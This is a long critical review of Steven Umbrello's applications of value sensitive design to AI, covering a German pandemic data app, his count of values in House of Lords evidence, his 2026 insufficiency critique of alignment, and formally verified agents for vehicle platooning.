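# Steven Umbrello's Applications of Value Sensitive Design to AI Systems

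## Value sensitive design and its procedure for AI

Value sensitive design (VSD) is a method of designing technology in which designers consider human values from the first plans onwards. Batya Friedman, an information scientist at the University of Washington, began it with colleagues in the 1990s, and researchers have since applied it to technologies such as web browsers, medical implants and energy systems. Since 2018, the philosopher Steven Umbrello has tried to make it usable for artificial intelligence.

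Umbrello holds a research fellowship at the University of Turin and is also managing director of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, according to the profile *Steven Umbrello* from 4TU, a federation of Dutch technical universities. He now draws on the theology of Bernard Lonergan, a Canadian Jesuit, to study how AI affects human knowledge, judgement and dignity. He published most of his papers on VSD and AI between 2018 and 2022.

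### Values, stakeholders and the three investigations

VSD starts from the claim that technology is not value-neutral. A design makes some actions easy and others hard, so it favours certain values before anyone uses the product. Critics reply that the values a technology serves depend on how people use it, since people use products for purposes no designer had in mind. In *Design for values*, Ibo van de Poel (2024) partly agrees. He argues that designers cannot control how people will use a product, but they do determine which actions are available to users.

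Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017), in *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*, define a value as "what is important to people in their lives", with an emphasis on ethics. Van de Poel, who teaches ethics and technology at Delft, points out that some people find it important to treat others worse because of their race or gender, which does not make discrimination morally valuable. Designers therefore cannot assume that whatever people say they value is morally valuable. He suggests that stakeholders and designers examine the stated values together, but this does not settle who makes the final decision.

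The method distinguishes direct stakeholders, who use or build a system, from indirect stakeholders, whom the system affects although they never interact with it. When researchers designed a phone app for bus passengers, for instance, bus drivers turned out to be important indirect stakeholders. Friedman and her colleagues ask designers to justify both including and excluding a group.

Value sensitive design involves three kinds of investigation, illustrated here by the cookies websites use to track visitors. A conceptual investigation analyses the values at stake, such as informed consent. Friedman's group concluded that informed consent requires users to receive the relevant information, understand it, and agree to it freely and competently. An empirical investigation uses interviews, surveys or observation to study the people concerned, and may find that users who asked for control over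 cookies dismiss the consent prompt without reading it. A technical investigation examines the browser itself and whether a different mechanism would support consent better.

Designers repeat all three investigations, in any order, because a finding in one can require them to revise a decision made in another. Umbrello and Angelo Frank De Bellis (2018), in *A Value-Sensitive Design Approach to Intelligent Agents*, give the example of a robot that helps an elderly person with daily tasks. Its designers first decide that the robot must ask permission before every small action, but then learn that the constant requests frustrate users and interfere with the help. So they go back to observing how people and the robot behave together, and they may also have to reconsider the robot's purpose.

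### From values to requirements

An engineer cannot build "welfare" or "privacy" directly, so van de Poel proposed a value hierarchy with three levels in 2013. Values are at the top. Norms are in the middle and state what a value requires in a given context. Design requirements are at the bottom and are the specific properties a system must have to satisfy a norm.

*From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018), by the Delft Design for Values Institute, recounts his example of housing for laying hens. The value is animal welfare. One norm that follows from it is that a hen should have enough living space, and one requirement that follows from that norm is at least 450 square centimetres of floor per hen. Designers can also work up the hierarchy by asking what a requirement is for, and so identify values that nobody had stated.

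The institute's account of the lecture raises the objection that someone must decide what a value means before anyone writes norms, and the three-level diagram has no place for that decision. Van de Poel's later chapter shows how much the decision affects a design. If a team designing a health app takes privacy to mean secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible and delete it after a while. If privacy means control over one's information, the app may collect more, but it needs an interface where users can choose who sees what and change their minds. If privacy means that information flows only where the norms of its setting allow (to a doctor, say, but not to an employer), the team must establish those norms before it builds anything.

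An audience member at the lecture asked whether a designer who cares about animal welfare should be designing a battery cage at all. Van de Poel agreed that the question matters morally but said his approach does not cover it. The hierarchy takes the project as given, which is a real limitation because a team can correctly derive every requirement for a product it should not have made.

Most designs have to serve several values, and moral overload occurs when a design cannot fully satisfy all the important values its stakeholders hold. Privacy and transparency often conflict. Outsiders can check an algorithm for unfair treatment more easily if they can see the records it learned from, but the people in those records have good reason to keep them private. Ishmaev, Dennis and van den Hoven (2021), in *Ethics in the COVID-19 pandemic*, describe how decision makers faced this conflict and several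 others during the pandemic. They also warn against false dilemmas. Many proposals presented health and privacy as alternatives, but the apps that gained the most users in Europe were narrow ones that used Bluetooth to warn people of exposure and stored no data centrally.

Van de Poel lists four ways to handle such conflicts. Designers can put the values on a common scale and look for the best total, or set a minimum for each value and accept any design that meets every minimum. They can also specify one of the values differently so that the requirements no longer clash, or invent a design that removes the conflict. Choosing among the four is a value judgement that the hierarchy does not help designers make.

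### The first proposal for intelligent agents

Umbrello and De Bellis wrote their 2018 chapter about intelligent agents, which are systems that take in information about their surroundings, decide and act. They observed that debates about these agents tend to focus on whom to blame after an accident, and they wanted designers to address values beforehand. Conceptual work would identify the stakeholders and the moral conduct they expect of the agent. Empirical work would measure how people respond to the agent, how it benefits them and how consistently it behaves. Technical work would determine, among other things, whether the agent needs a body or should exist only as software. They propose safety, efficacy and proportionality as starting values and recommend fitting VSD into existing engineering practices.

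The chapter does not follow this procedure through for an actual system. Its most concrete case, the care robot, comes from earlier work by the ethicist Aimee van Wynsberghe, and the chapter does not turn any of the values in that case into a requirement that an engineer could test. Umbrello and De Bellis acknowledge that VSD had "yet to be applied" to the design of intelligent agents, and they call for further research and testing. They also rely on the idea that cultures share certain basic values, while conceding that philosophers dispute it.

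### Why machine learning needs a modified procedure

Umbrello returned to the problem with van de Poel in *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles* (Umbrello and van de Poel, 2021). They count the 2018 chapter among the studies that do not account for the particular problems of AI, which they think arise because AI systems learn.

They imagine a tax office that trains a neural network to pick out returns for closer inspection. Ordinary VSD would translate one value at stake, freedom from bias, into a requirement that the network not use ethnicity as an input, and then into a further requirement that it not use stand-ins for ethnicity such as postcodes. Bias can still enter through unrepresentative training data, or through the past judgements of civil servants whom the network learns to imitate. Even if the office removes those sources too, the network may learn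 to behave as if it followed a biased rule that nobody wrote. Such bias is emergent, because it arises from the learning and no designer foresaw it. It is also opaque, because inspecting the network may not reveal it. A system can thus "disembody" the values that its designers put in.

Umbrello and van de Poel think the office could address the problem by training the network to optimise for fairness as well as for the number of frauds it catches. But they conclude that learning systems need norms that older technologies did not, and they make three changes to VSD.

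The first change supplies those norms. Luciano Floridi, Josh Cowls and colleagues had drawn up seven factors for AI projects that aim to benefit society, known as "AI for Social Good". Umbrello and van de Poel place these factors on the middle level of the value hierarchy. On the level above, they place four values from the European Commission's expert group on AI: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Explicability means that people can understand how a system works and that someone is accountable for it.

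| Factor, used as a norm | What it asks of designers | Value above it |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifiability and incremental deployment | State requirements that a test could show to be unmet, and release the system in steps | Prevention of harm |
| Safeguards against the manipulation of predictors | Stop people from gaming the inputs that drive the result | Fairness |
| Receiver-contextualised intervention | Give users options that suit their abilities, preferences and goals | Autonomy |
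| Receiver-contextualised explanation and transparent purposes | Explain aims and workings in terms that the audience can follow | Explicability |
| Privacy protection and data subject consent | Respect people's wishes about the use and storage of their data | Autonomy, prevention of harm |
| Situational fairness | Remove irrelevant variables and their stand-ins from the data | Fairness |
| Human-friendly semanticisation | Keep the meanings that a system assigns in line with people's own understanding | Autonomy, explicability |

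In the tax case, situational fairness covers what ordinary VSD already did. Releasing the system in steps addresses emergent bias, since officials can catch the bias before the system reaches everyone. The norms on explanation and meaning address opacity and may sometimes require a team to give up a particular machine learning technique.

The second change separates values that a design should promote from values that it should respect. Because a system could harm nobody and still do no good, Umbrello and van de Poel want designers to pursue a positive goal, and they propose the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. They call these goals the best approximation of what people collectively value, but do not argue for that claim. Designers turn a promoted value, such as public health, into a criterion to meet as far as possible, and a respected value, such as fairness, into a constraint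 that every acceptable design must meet, however much good it does otherwise. Umbrello and van de Poel warn that without these constraints, a company could use a worthy goal to excuse a system that violates basic ethical principles.

The third change extends VSD to the system's whole life. A network that met every requirement at launch may drift afterwards, so designers have to keep monitoring it and redesign it when its effects on values change.

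### The four phases in a pandemic app

Umbrello and van de Poel arrange the modified method in four phases, which a team repeats as needed. They illustrate the phases with Corona-Datenspende ("corona data donation"), an app that the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's federal agency for disease control, announced on 7 April 2020. Users volunteered their postcode and data from their phones and smartwatches, such as resting heart rate, sleep and activity. The app used machine learning to look for signs of infection, and the institute mapped the results by district. The paper loosely calls this a contact-tracing app, though the app it describes did not track who had met whom.

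Context analysis comes first. In this case, the context was the pandemic. Governments wanted to protect public health and reopen the economy, and an app seemed to offer a way to do some of both.

In the next phase, value identification, the team draws on three sources. The promoted value is good health, the third of the UN goals. The respected values are the four from the European expert group. The remaining values come from the context and its stakeholders, and the paper's most specific worries are found here. Employers or transport companies might demand the app, making its use voluntary in name only. People might then switch off their phones to keep their freedom of movement. Sixty Dutch scientists and experts had warned their government that a tracing app could stigmatise people and could increase infections by giving users a false sense of security. These worries all come from published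 criticism, much of it about other apps. Umbrello and van de Poel interviewed no users of Corona-Datenspende and applied their procedure to it retrospectively.

In the third phase, designers formulate design requirements. From prevention of harm, the paper takes privacy and consent as one norm, which requires that the app replace users' names with pseudonyms and present clear terms of use in its interface. From situational fairness, it derives the requirements that the app should avoid data sets that could lead to bias about poorer neighbourhoods and should let users correct or erase their data.

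These requirements are less exact than 450 square centimetres per hen. "Clear terms of use", for example, comes with no test of clarity. The paper itself points out that someone may still be able to re-identify the person behind a pseudonym, so an app could meet the requirement to use pseudonyms and still fall short of the norm. Data at postcode level can also expose a whole district to discrimination even when no individual is identifiable. The hierarchy shows where a requirement came from, but a team has to find out by other means whether it is enough.

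Monitoring belongs in the last phase, prototyping. The Robert Koch Institute released its app directly to the public because of the emergency, which Umbrello and van de Poel think may have been unwise. They sensibly recommend trials of increasing size, like those for new drugs. Engineers can deal with some privacy problems during design, by storing data on the phone or deleting it after a set time, but nobody can predict without a trial whether people who have the app will be less careful about keeping their distance. If a trial reveals a new value or an unexpected effect, the team begins another round of design.

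The paper does not say who should do this monitoring once a system is in use, or who could order the system's withdrawal. To notice that a system has lost a value, observers would also need a way to tell that it had that value in the first place, but van de Poel wrote in 2024 that no good methods exist for checking whether a design embeds the values its makers intended.

Users of the procedure have three tasks, and Umbrello has worked on each. They must collect values from people who disagree, which he attempted in a 2019 paper on coordinating the stakeholders of AI. They must turn those values into requirements that engineers can build and test, which he addressed in his work on driverless cars and care robots. They must also get engineers to do both as part of their ordinary work, with aids such as envisioning cards, a deck of prompts about stakeholders, values and long-term effects.

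## Finding shared values in the House of Lords evidence on AI

The companies, campaigners, officials and academics with a stake in AI seldom meet, which makes it hard for designers to collect their values. Umbrello (2019), in *Beneficial Artificial Intelligence Coordination by Means of a Value Sensitive Design Approach*, used evidence that such groups had already given to a parliamentary inquiry. He searched it for shared values, hoping that a list of them would help the groups coordinate.

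In June 2017 the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the UK Parliament, set up a Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence to examine what progress in AI would mean for the economy, ethics and society. The committee published its report, *AI in the UK* (2018), on 16 April 2018. The report called for the country to put ethics at the centre of AI's development and use, according to UK Parliament's *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords Committee* (2018).

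Umbrello chose this inquiry because it had a clear beginning and end, attracted press attention and left a public record. He also had a precedent in the work of Dignum and colleagues, who in 2016 inferred shared values from what the Dutch government, campaign groups and companies had written about shale gas. But the government dropped shale gas extraction, so, as critics pointed out, the researchers had no way to elicit specific design considerations. Umbrello did not have this problem because AI systems were already in wide use.

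### Reading the evidence in both directions

The evidence consisted of 223 written submissions and transcripts of 57 oral testimonies. Umbrello read all of it and sorted the witnesses into four groups by their stated affiliations. He then applied van de Poel's value hierarchy in both directions.

When reading downwards, Umbrello started from a value that a witness named and looked for ways to realise it. Many witnesses named transparency, and a common proposal for achieving it was to give users and designers access to a system's source code. When reading upwards, he started from a specific demand and inferred the value behind it. For example, he read a demand that developers check how varied their data sets are as pointing to diversity. He found diversity and inclusivity only by reading upwards. He considers the upward reading necessary for AI in general, because so many systems already exist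 that designers can no longer settle the values first.

Umbrello took some starting values from earlier work on VSD, including safety, privacy, accountability and sustainability, and drew the rest from the evidence. His final list of twelve values omits safety and sustainability, and he does not explain why. His table counts the submissions in each group that supported a value, either by naming it or by proposing something from which he could infer it. The totals below are the sums of his four columns.

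| Value | Academics | NGOs and think tanks | Governmental bodies | Industry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 62 | 27 | 13 | 44 | 146 |
| Control | 65 | 35 | 7 | 34 | 141 |
| Security | 44 | 33 | 9 | 35 | 121 |
| Consent | 35 | 25 | 5 | 19 | 84 |
| Accountability | 35 | 10 | 10 | 25 | 80 |
| Responsibility | 41 | 15 | 4 | 18 | 78 |
| Diversity | 26 | 14 | 5 | 24 | 69 |
| Efficiency | 19 | 16 | 5 | 19 | 59 |
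| Data privacy | 9 | 5 | 5 | 14 | 33 |
| Inclusivity | 7 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 23 |
| Accessibility | 4 | 5 | 3 | 7 | 19 |
| Explainability | 5 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 15 |

Umbrello concludes that the groups share a set of values because every value has some support in every group. The emphasis varies, however, with academics and NGOs raising control most often, and governmental bodies and companies raising transparency most often. More than half of the support for responsibility came from academics. It is hard to say more because the table does not give the number of submissions from each group. For example, the thirteen governmental bodies that supported transparency could be nearly all of those that made submissions, or a minority. The overall share is also uncertain, since transparency appears in 65% of the submissions if Umbrello counted only the written ones, and in 52% if he included the oral testimonies.

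The table's row for data privacy is inconsistent with the rest of the paper. Umbrello writes that privacy came third, but the table gives it 33 mentions, which puts it ninth. The third bar in his chart shows 127 mentions, with 46 from academics, 36 from NGOs, 8 from governmental bodies and 37 from companies. The other eleven bars match the other eleven rows of the table exactly, so this bar must be data privacy. The error matters because it changes which groups appear to emphasise privacy. In the table, companies raise it more than any other group and NGOs hardly mention it, whereas in the chart it is the value NGOs raise most often. Umbrello's discussion treats privacy as one of the three leading values, so the chart is probably the version he meant.

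### How far the count can be trusted

The ranking of values depends heavily on how Umbrello sorted words into values. He reports that witnesses sometimes used "transparency", "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably, and that the committee settled on "intelligibility". Yet he counts explainability separately, which puts it last with 15 mentions while transparency comes first. He also doesn't define "control", the second most popular value. It could mean people's control over their own data, which overlaps with privacy, or human control over machines, which is a different concern.

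Umbrello was the only author, and he does not report that anyone else checked his sorting. A second reader would have been useful, because inferring a value from a technical demand takes judgement. For *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence*, Cociancig and Heuer (2026) reviewed 37 studies that apply VSD to AI, and the second author went over the first author's coding until the two agreed. Such a check shows whether another person can apply the categories, although the categories could still be wrong.

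The committee's remit may also have influenced the ranking. The original proposal for the inquiry listed individuals' privacy rights and transparency in the use of "big data" among its topics, so witnesses had a reason to mention both even if they would not have raised them unprompted.

The journal published its peer reviews, and one reviewer asked Umbrello to show that the evidence represented the population by age, gender, occupation, education and family size, which he could not do. In the final version, he concedes that the values are those of "experts" and do not cover everyone whom AI affects, and he leaves the characteristics the reviewer listed to later research. This is a serious limitation for a method that emphasizes indirect stakeholders, because someone whom an algorithm has refused a loan is much less likely to write to a Lords committee than the bank's trade association is.

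In the published reviews of *Beneficial Artificial Intelligence Coordination*, both reviewers also asked how the approach compared with others. The final discussion contains no such comparison, so readers cannot tell whether VSD revealed anything that an ordinary content analysis would have missed. The second reviewer wanted a clearer statement of the method, with its assumptions and hypotheses. Neither reviewer mentioned the discrepancy over privacy. Umbrello submitted the paper on 18 December 2018 and the journal accepted it on 2 January 2019, according to the publisher's page.

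Umbrello acknowledges that he left out technical investigations, which he calls critical to VSD. His discussion of transparency comes closest to one. Chris Reed, a law professor at Queen Mary University of London, had told the committee that transparency can mean either that developers can explain in advance how a system will decide, or that they can only find out afterwards by testing it. Umbrello reasons that finding out afterwards is difficult and sometimes impossible, so designers should require a system to explain its logic and inputs continually from the start. He does not examine whether any existing system could do this, or how an engineer would tell a true explanation from one that is plausible but false.

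Umbrello argues that VSD makes conflicts between values visible, but his count of mentions also shows little about disagreement. It does not record whether a witness would give up some privacy for more transparency, and two groups may both ask for transparency but want different things from it. He found a shared vocabulary, which is a reasonable place to begin negotiations. He is similarly modest in recommending that committees acknowledge the common values, take them to groups they had not consulted, and check whether the overlap holds before deriving requirements.

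In December 2020, a follow-up Lords report urged the government to move from deciding what the ethics are to working out how to instil them in AI systems, according to UK Parliament's *No room for Government complacency on artificial intelligence, says new Lords report* (2020).

### What people value and what designers ought to build

A perfect count would still face an objection that the philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits published in 2011. Because VSD uses findings about what people value to help decide what designers should do, it risks the naturalistic fallacy, the mistake of inferring what ought to be from what is. Even if every witness had asked for efficiency, its popularity would not show that a designer may sacrifice consent to get it.

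Some of the things people value are not moral. *Value-sensitive design and global digital health* mentions lists of values that include morning tea and a walk in the woods, and recommends that designers first work out which values are moral and treat the others, such as cost, only as factors in a trade-off. Umbrello's twelve values would need the same sorting, since efficiency is listed as the equal of accountability. Jacobs (2020), in *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies*, adds that VSD can obscure the voice of its practitioners and so claim unearned moral authority. In the Lords study, Umbrello decided which value each demand expressed, although the results appear as the witnesses' values.

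The founders of VSD chose not to commit it to an ethical theory. Cociancig and Heuer report that Friedman and her co-author David Hendry defend this choice by saying that moral discourse is "rife with disagreement", and see the choice as a source of flexibility. Their defence does not tell a designer what to do when stakeholders want something wrong.

Umbrello gives a partial reply in his 2019 paper. He says designers should continue their own conceptual analysis alongside the evidence from stakeholders, and that neither should automatically take priority. Designers who follow this advice won't simply build whatever is popular, but they have no rule for when their analysis and the evidence conflict.

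Umbrello and van de Poel went further in 2021, conceding that stakeholders' values may lack ethical importance and that stakeholders may fail to mention values that matter. Their procedure therefore adds the UN goals and the European AI principles to what stakeholders say, and requires designers to select values "from a normative point of view". But they justify the UN goals by what people collectively value, and they introduce the AI principles by pointing to a widespread consensus. Both are still facts about what people believe. Agreement reached through argument is better evidence than a count of mentions, but it does not remove the objection.

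Manders-Huits suggested adding a substantive ethical theory. *Parity and the Resolution of Value Conflicts in Design* describes how van Wynsberghe did this for healthcare robots, using an ethics of care with four elements: attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness. Jacobs draws on the capability approach, which focuses on what people are really able to do and be. In *Refining Value Sensitive Design*, Cenci and Cawthorne (2020) propose a procedural ethics, which concentrates on how people should reach a decision together.

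A theory gives designers grounds for overruling a popular but bad value. But stakeholders who reject the theory have no reason to accept the result, which is awkward if the purpose is to coordinate people who disagree. Cociancig and Heuer found that only two of the 37 studies they examined took their values from an explicit theory, and they judge that the only practical effect was to replace one list of values with another. They would let researchers choose the theory but require them to state it. That seems right for the Lords study too, because a stated theory would at least have let readers challenge Umbrello's choices.

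### The insufficiency critique

Manders-Huits asked whether stakeholders' values are the right ones to build in. In July 2026, Umbrello asked who chooses the values of AI systems. He started from *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter on Church teaching) that Pope Leo XIV signed on 15 May 2026 and the Vatican released ten days later. In it, the pope warns that AI is not neutral, because those who build, pay for and deploy a system pass their own values on to it, as Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026) reports.

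Paragraph 107 concerns alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. Leo writes that "a more moral AI is not enough" if a few people determine its morality, and he asks for open discussion of the ethical frameworks involved. Umbrello (2026), in *Industry Self-Flagging and the Insufficiency Critique of Alignment*, calls this the insufficiency critique and sets it out as an argument with three premises:

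1. AI systems necessarily encode some moral vision, through what they refuse, recommend, classify and optimise.
2. Whoever controls training and alignment determines that vision.
3. Unless the public deliberates politically about that vision, a few people's moral outlook becomes the ethical basis of public life by default.

Umbrello concludes that alignment is necessary but insufficient, because even if a company gave its system exactly the values it intended, the public would have had no part in choosing them. He distinguishes this point from the familiar demand for democratic control over how people use AI, since he is concerned with the values that developers put into the model.

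He says people in the field tend to dismiss such arguments as commentary from outsiders. He replies that AI laboratories and their affiliates have published the same diagnosis, and he discusses five papers as evidence, though most of them are about something else. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple found that the reasoning models of 2025 failed on puzzles above a certain complexity, but newer models have since replaced those. Kazemi and colleagues studied how fragile models' refusals are. Bariach and colleagues at Microsoft AI described the risks that arise when users believe a system is conscious. Cloud and colleagues showed that one model can pass a trait to another, such as a preference for owls, through training data that never mentions it.

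These papers concern technical limits and users' perceptions, and a laboratory could solve all of these problems and still choose its model's values in private. Umbrello separates the insufficiency critique from the claim that alignment fails technically, so evidence of technical failure cannot establish the critique. The owl experiment even counts against his second premise, because if traits can spread through data in ways developers cannot filter, the people who control training do not fully determine what a model values.

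The fifth paper is closer to his point. Favaro and Clark, writing for the Anthropic Institute, reported that Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026. They also endorsed the option of a coordinated slowdown if laboratories could verify one another's compliance. Umbrello infers that fewer and fewer people make the decisions about AI, and that even a series of correct decisions would steadily reduce the room to consider alternatives. This inference bears on who chooses, but it is his own addition to their findings on automation.

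The editorial shows signs of haste. Umbrello names Yoshua Bengio as a co-author of the Apple paper, but his own reference list has "Bengio, S." The journal, which his institute publishes, accepted the text a day after receiving it. However, the three premises do not depend on the laboratory papers, and they are plausible if the second says that developers strongly influence a model's values rather than determine them.

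### Public input and the proposed remedy

Umbrello does not discuss AI laboratories' attempts to consult the public about their models' values. OpenAI published one such study, *Collective alignment*, in August 2025. The company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Each participant saw between 5 and 20 prompts on which people might reasonably differ, ranked four possible answers to each and gave reasons. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec and agreed with the participants about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

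OpenAI then derived general rules from these reactions, much as Umbrello had inferred values from specific demands. In one version, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes to the Model Spec, and in another, a model did so. The researcher noticed that participants would want the model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the automated version missed this.

The exercise shows that a laboratory can ask outsiders about the values in the model itself, the level Umbrello has in mind, but it falls well short of the deliberation he wants. Participants had to read English, and OpenAI selected the prompts. They gave individual preferences on separate cases without weighing one principle against another, and OpenAI did not check whether they agreed with the rules it had inferred. Its internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest. OpenAI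 lists legitimacy among the work's limitations, because people may find the automated steps hard to interpret. It says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in such mechanisms.

Umbrello proposes VSD as part of the remedy, calling it a tested framework that explicitly addresses the gap in deliberation. But there is little evidence that it has been tested on generative AI, the kind of system at the centre of debates about alignment. Of the 37 studies that Cociancig and Heuer examined, only one mentioned generative AI, and only one reported repeating any of the investigations. They also found that researchers rarely explain how they identified the stakeholders.

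A larger difficulty is that VSD helps a design team identify whom to consult but leaves the decision with the team. A company could follow every step, as OpenAI followed some, and its own staff would still determine the morality of its models. In the sentence after the passage Umbrello quotes (reproduced in The Catholic Herald, 2026), Leo instead asks for "more active political involvement" that can slow development and protect communities' opportunities to take part and ask questions.

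Umbrello calls for public institutions as well as better design, and suggests that international bodies, professional associations and universities could build them. The Lords committee already had some of the features he describes, since it took evidence in public and published the transcripts. But it could only make recommendations, and Umbrello does not say what power the new institutions would have over a laboratory that rejected their conclusions.

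## Turning values into requirements for driverless cars and care robots

Engineers need more than a list of shared values to know what to build. Umbrello and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who works on AI safety, took up this problem in *Designing AI for Explainability and Verifiability*, published online in May 2021 and in print in 2022. They imagine a driverless car that swerves onto the pavement and kills a pedestrian. Its designers cannot reconstruct why it swerved. It is hard to blame them because they never programmed it to do so, and punishing the car makes little sense. Umbrello and Yampolskiy therefore propose cars whose decisions engineers can explain and verify.

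### Stakeholders and the purpose of transparency

Umbrello and Yampolskiy identify stakeholders by tracing a car from its development to its use. The direct stakeholders are the engineers who build it and the people who drive or ride in it. The indirect stakeholders are the companies that commission it and the public, especially pedestrians. Pedestrians don't fit this division well, because someone crossing in front of a driverless car interacts with it when they judge whether it will stop, and they may also wave it on. The paper partly allows for this by saying that the roles depend on the scenario.

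Umbrello and Yampolskiy did not ask any of these groups what they value. They took safety and respect for traffic rules from how people already use roads, and added trust, autonomy, transparency and privacy through conceptual analysis.

Transparency ranked first in Umbrello's count of the Lords evidence, but here he and Yampolskiy treat it as a means to other values. It helps engineers see how well a car performs, and it lets investigators trace a decision after an accident and work out who is responsible. However, a law that made manufacturers publish all their source code could help people tamper with it and discourage companies from innovating, and most passengers would not understand the code. Open access to driving records would also expose people's habits. Designers should therefore ask what a disclosure is for and who needs it.

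This correction is useful because it moves transparency down from the top of the value hierarchy and makes designers state which value transparency serves. The same reasoning applies to explainability and verifiability, which the paper calls values, though Umbrello and Yampolskiy do not draw this conclusion. People want to explain and verify a car's decisions mainly because they want safe cars and someone to be held responsible for accidents.

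### Decision matrix algorithms and agents with beliefs

Umbrello and Yampolskiy propose building values into a car through its "decision matrix algorithms", which they describe as ranking how strongly different pieces of data bear on a decision, so that the car can choose whether to accelerate, brake or swerve. Their main example is AdaBoost, a machine learning method that trains a series of weak classifiers, each concentrating on the cases the previous ones got wrong, and combines their votes. Designers can influence such a system by choosing its training data and a type of model that people can interpret.

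The term is loose. The paper also mentions clustering, support vector machines and neural network regression, which have little in common except that they learn from data. It gives no example of a decision matrix, so an engineer would not know what to put in the rows and columns.

The other half of the proposal, the belief-desire-intention agent, is clearer. This is a program that explicitly represents what is true (its beliefs), what it is trying to achieve (its desires) and what it is currently doing to achieve that (its intentions). Programmers give it a set of plans, each specifying a goal or belief that triggers it, the conditions under which it may run, and the actions to take.

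In a car, such an agent would make high-level decisions, such as whether to change lanes, while a separate control system continuously adjusted the steering and speed. Engineers could then explain a decision by looking up which plan ran and which beliefs and goals triggered it. They could also use formal verification, which means showing by mathematical proof or exhaustive checking that a program or a model of it has a stated property. Exhaustive checking is feasible for a small agent because its beliefs and messages have a limited number of combinations.

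Umbrello and Yampolskiy do not explain how the two halves fit together. A trained classifier has no plans that an engineer could read. Classifiers could supply the agent's beliefs, such as "there is a pedestrian ahead", and the agent could decide how to act on them. Verifying the agent would then not catch the classifiers' mistakes, because it would take those beliefs as given.

### From safety to a checked property

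The proposal relies on *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (Kamali, Dennis and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2017). A platoon is a convoy in which a professional driver steers the first vehicle and the others follow it automatically. Each following vehicle has a belief-desire-intention agent, ordinary controllers for speed and steering, and a component between them that turns streams of sensor data into simple facts for the agent.

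To join in the middle of a platoon, a vehicle asks the leader for permission. The leader tells another vehicle to open a gap of about 17 metres and gives permission once the gap exists. The joining vehicle's driver then changes lanes manually. Automatic speed control takes over in the new lane, and automatic steering follows when the vehicle is less than 20 metres from the one in front. Finally, the leader has the gap reduced to about 5 metres.

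Umbrello and Yampolskiy cite the study by Kamali and colleagues as an example of engineers designing for safety. The study does not use VSD, and Umbrello and Yampolskiy do not apply the value hierarchy to it. The table below shows the hierarchy applied to the first step of joining.

| Level | Content | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Safety | Both papers |
| Norm | No vehicle should move into a platoon before there is room for it | Neither paper; added for illustration |
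| Design requirement | A vehicle must start changing lanes only after the leader has confirmed that it may join | Kamali and colleagues |
| Agent rule | If the goal is to join, and the agent believes that the leader has agreed but not that it has changed lanes, then switch off automatic control and start the lane change | Kamali and colleagues, slightly simplified |
| Checked property | If a vehicle has the goal of joining but never believes that the leader has agreed, it never starts to change lanes | Kamali and colleagues |

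The links from safety to the norm and from the norm to the requirement are therefore illustrative, while the links from the requirement to the rule and the property come from the study. In simplified notation, the property is:

□(G join ∧ ¬B agreement) → □¬D change lanes

Here □ means "always", G marks a goal, B a belief and D an action. A program called AJPF checked the agent's actual code by running through the possible combinations of beliefs and messages, which took about 12 hours.

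This property protects people only if the leader's agreement means there really is room. AJPF was too slow to check a whole platoon, so the team hand-built a simplified model of a leader and three followers. A second tool, Uppaal, checked it in under three seconds. In the model, a vehicle never receives permission before another has made space for it, and joining takes between 50 and 90 seconds. The team also proved that both sets of results hold for the complete system, assuming that the agents' computation takes negligible time and that the models cover everything the vehicles and their communications can do.

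This property is far more exact than "clear terms of use" in the pandemic app, since an engineer can establish whether the agent's code satisfies it. But it concerns what the agent believes, so if a faulty sensor reports that the lane change is complete, the agent can switch on automatic speed control in the wrong lane without violating any property. Kamali and colleagues did not formally verify the speed and steering controllers, which they left to the standard methods of control engineering.

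They also left out the procedures for delayed communication, which would keep the platoon safe during a short delay and dissolve it after a serious one. When they added these procedures, AJPF could no longer verify any property. The omission is serious because a convoy depends on messages between vehicles, and the failed verification shows how quickly exhaustive checking becomes impractical, even for a small agent.

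VSD could contribute most when the requirements are chosen, before the checking starts. Kamali and colleagues took their requirements from existing platooning procedures and consulted no stakeholders. A motorist who has to get past a long row of lorries to reach an exit, for instance, might want a lower maximum length for the platoon. Drivers inside the platoon have an interest in their autonomy. The requirements let a vehicle leave without the leader's permission in an emergency, but the property the team checked for leaving makes no such exception. A designer who had started from the drivers' autonomy would have had a reason to check the emergency case too.

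### What the proposal leaves out

Umbrello and Yampolskiy concede that the rigid structure of their system rules out built-in learning, planning and adaptation. This seems inconsistent with their use of decision matrix algorithms, which are trained models. They may mean that the car would stop learning once it was on the road, but a classifier that no longer changes can still be opaque.

They also concede that verification would cover the controller code and not a full model of the car. Their claim that it ensures the agent "does not violate designed values such as safety" is too strong, because at most it ensures that the agent follows certain rules given its beliefs. They did not build or test a system of their own, and the platoons they rely on have a human driver at the front, while a driverless taxi has none.

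They also don't offer a measure of explainability. They ask how anyone could measure it and suggest that looking at performance may be more practical. But good performance wouldn't solve the problem they set out to solve, because a car could perform very well over millions of miles while nobody could explain the one time it swerved onto the pavement.

Yampolskiy had already argued on his own that explanation and verification have limits. In *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016), he says that a proof that a program is correct is only as reliable as the person or software that verified it. That verifier needs checking too, and so on without end. More checking therefore makes correctness more probable but never certain. He thinks the problem is worse for AI, because it can act in situations its designers did not foresee, and he suggests that systems become harder to verify as they become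 more capable.

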